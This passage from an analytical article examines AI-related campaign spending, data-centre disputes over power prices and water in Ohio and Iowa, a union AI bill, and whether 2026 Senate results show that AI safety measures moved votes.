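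AI super PACs also tend to avoid mentioning AI in their advertisements. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) describes a catalogue containing more than 175 of these advertisements, most of which did not discuss AI. A committee that wants a grateful ally in Congress has to help that person win, and a message about prices or immigration may do that better. Tomorrow Together's advertisements therefore may not have told Ohioans anything about AI rules.

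The biggest spenders in Ohio focused on subjects other than AI. Senate Majority PAC, the main Democratic super PAC for Senate races, announced a further $24 million for television advertisements that would blame Husted for higher prices, tariffs, the war in Iran and cuts to Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Three environmental groups spent $9 million on a campaign that tried to link him to a scandal at an electricity company (Cama, 2026, *Greens take on Husted in $9M Ohio Senate race ad campaign*). The main Republican committee spent $80.9 million against Brown, according to Semblen, and one of its advertisements was about gender surgery for children.

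### Data centres in Iowa and Ohio

Data centres were the AI issue that voters were most likely to encounter near home. Ohio had more than 200 built or planned, by Brown's count, many of them around Columbus.

Power bills were a large part of the dispute in Ohio. The state belongs to PJM, a regional electricity market that covers all or part of 13 states. PJM holds auctions to pay power plants to be available when demand is highest. If forecasts of demand rise faster than new plants can open, the auction price rises for all capacity, and utilities pass the cost on to customers. The price went from about $29 per megawatt-day for the year starting in June 2024 to about $270 for the following year, and the market's independent monitor attributed much of the increase to data centres. Data centres can therefore raise household bills even in other states.

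Ohio's utility regulator also tried to protect households from a different expense, the cost of power lines built for data centres that may never open. In July 2025 it approved a rule for large new data centres served by AEP Ohio, the utility in the Columbus area. Their owners must pay for at least 85% of the power they say they need, even if they use less, for up to 12 years.

Iowa's arguments have been more about water and farmland. Data centres often use water to cool their computers. The Associated Press reported that in July 2022, while OpenAI was finishing training GPT-4 in West Des Moines, Microsoft's data centres there used about 11.5 million gallons of water, 6% of the district's total. The local waterworks had already said it would consider more Microsoft projects only if the company could cut its peak use considerably. In Linn County, which includes Cedar Rapids, officials drew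 up zoning rules on water use and distance from homes after Google became interested in land near a closed nuclear plant.

In October, Embold Research conducted a poll for Heatmap Pro, which sells research on local opposition to energy projects. Stanciuc reports that 71% of respondents would oppose a data centre near where they live.

This result and November's local votes against data centres measure something different from Inquire's result, so combining them does not show that the public is against AI. Residents who oppose a data centre want to avoid local problems such as noise, lost farmland and pressure on the water supply, none of which government testing of AI models would reduce. Nor does a local ban make any model safer, because the company can train the same model in another county.

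Different people also make the decisions. Zoning boards, county supervisors and state utility regulators deal with land and power, while only Congress could require every developer in the country to submit new models for testing. Someone in rural Ohio who uses a chatbot every day and thinks it perfectly safe may still oppose a data centre across the road, and a construction worker who fears advanced AI may want a job building that data centre.

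The two opinions overlap. Some people dislike AI in general and will oppose anything connected with it. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, support for keeping data centres out fell by 19 points when people could instead choose data centres with guardrails on the AI. The Heatmap question did not test that, and it asked about a building near the respondent's home, where many people would also object to a warehouse or a power station.

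Ohio's Senate campaign made it harder to separate anger about power bills from anger about data centres, because Brown's supporters were attacking Husted over an electricity company and over data centres at the same time. A voter angry about a power bill had therefore heard at least two explanations for it, only one of which involved AI. Ohio is a plausible example of the data centre anger that Chow thinks helped Democrats, but any votes it moved there would not be evidence that the ten AI safety measures also moved votes.

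### The AFL-CIO's bill

Unions have reason to want both data centres and AI rules. Data centres create construction jobs, many of them for union members, though most end when the building is finished. But AI may replace workers or let employers monitor them more closely.

Days before the election, the AFL-CIO announced that it was writing its own AI bill. Its president, Liz Shuler, said "Data centers will be built," according to Stanciuc. That separates the federation from people who want a moratorium. If data centers are going to be built anyway, unions can gain more by bargaining over who builds them and what protection workers get from the AI that runs in them.

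The federation had already published its principles for AI in October 2025. They focus on work, including workers' right to bargain over new technology and limits on harmful uses by employers. A bill based on them would overlap only partly with Inquire's list, which, judging by the published measures, was about dangerous models and protecting children.

Ohio's unions were split between Brown and Husted. The state AFL-CIO, the United Auto Workers and the United Steelworkers endorsed Brown. Building trades councils in Cleveland and northwest Ohio supported Husted, as did local branches of the Operating Engineers, whose members run heavy construction equipment. The work they get from data centres may be one reason these groups supported Husted, but the electricians' union, which also gets work from data centres, endorsed Brown.

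A union federation can't introduce a bill, so it needs a member of Congress to do so. Bills that have not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will expire, which left almost no time for a new proposal in the old Congress. The election improved the federation's prospects because Democrats will chair the committees in both chambers. Trump could still veto a bill, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

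### Did the results bear out the memo?

The two results barely test the memo's prediction that safety measures would help candidates who championed them and hurt those who opposed them, because neither Republican appears to have campaigned against the measures.

Neither Husted's loss nor Brown's win shows whether the memo was right. Husted sponsored a chatbot bill and lost, which could count against the memo, but he might have lost by more without the bill. Brown's win could count in the memo's favour because he attacked his opponent over AI's data centres. However, Democrats with quite different campaigns were winning all over Ohio, so he might have won anyway.

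AI drove 1% of votes in Cygnal's national survey. If the share was the same in Iowa and Ohio, and all of those voters switched from the Republican to the Democrat because of AI, the gap between the candidates would have changed by two points. That is less than half of Turek's lead and an even smaller part of Brown's. The effect could have been larger if some people who voted on the cost of living were thinking of data centres.

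Inquire's own figures also suggest that voters did not choose a party by its reputation on AI. In Ohio, 39% of respondents trusted Democrats more on AI, but Brown won 50% of the vote. Unless the sample was very unrepresentative, about one voter in nine must have supported him without preferring his party on AI. In Iowa, the same comparison gives at least one in 14.

Voting by age also shows that attitudes to AI were not what divided Ohio's electorate. Older voters were keener on AI safeguards than under-30s in the Fox News poll from May, yet in Ohio's exit poll people aged 65 and over voted for Husted by 56% to 41%, while voters under 30 chose Brown by 69% to 25%. Age is related to many other opinions, so AI may still have influenced some older voters.

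Data centres were a major issue in Ohio's Senate race and apparently not in Iowa's, yet both states swung by about 17 points from Trump's lead in 2024 to the Democrat's lead in 2026. If Brown's attacks had gained him several points, one might expect a larger swing in Ohio. But the races differed too much for this comparison to settle the matter, since Brown was a famous former senator and tariffs were straining Iowa's farm economy.

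The two victories also aren't independent tests, because voters in both states were reacting to the same president and many of the same prices. If the Democrat won in Iowa, the Democrat in Ohio was likely to win too, whatever either candidate thought about AI.

Results in other races are also hard to interpret. After the election, Public First called the outcome "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". But Stan, citing Fortune's tally of the closest races, reports that most Republicans backed by either network lost, including those backed by supporters of regulation. A candidate's party seems to have mattered more than which side of the AI debate funded them. In July, when most of the money had already gone to primaries, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) found no clear sign that candidates were winning or losing because of AI alone.

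A better test would cover many races and compare candidates who had publicly supported mandatory testing with candidates of the same party in similar districts who had opposed it. If the supporters did better than their districts' past voting would predict, that would be evidence for the memo's advice. Researchers would still have to account for how candidates choose their positions, since a cautious politician in a close race is more likely to choose a popular one.
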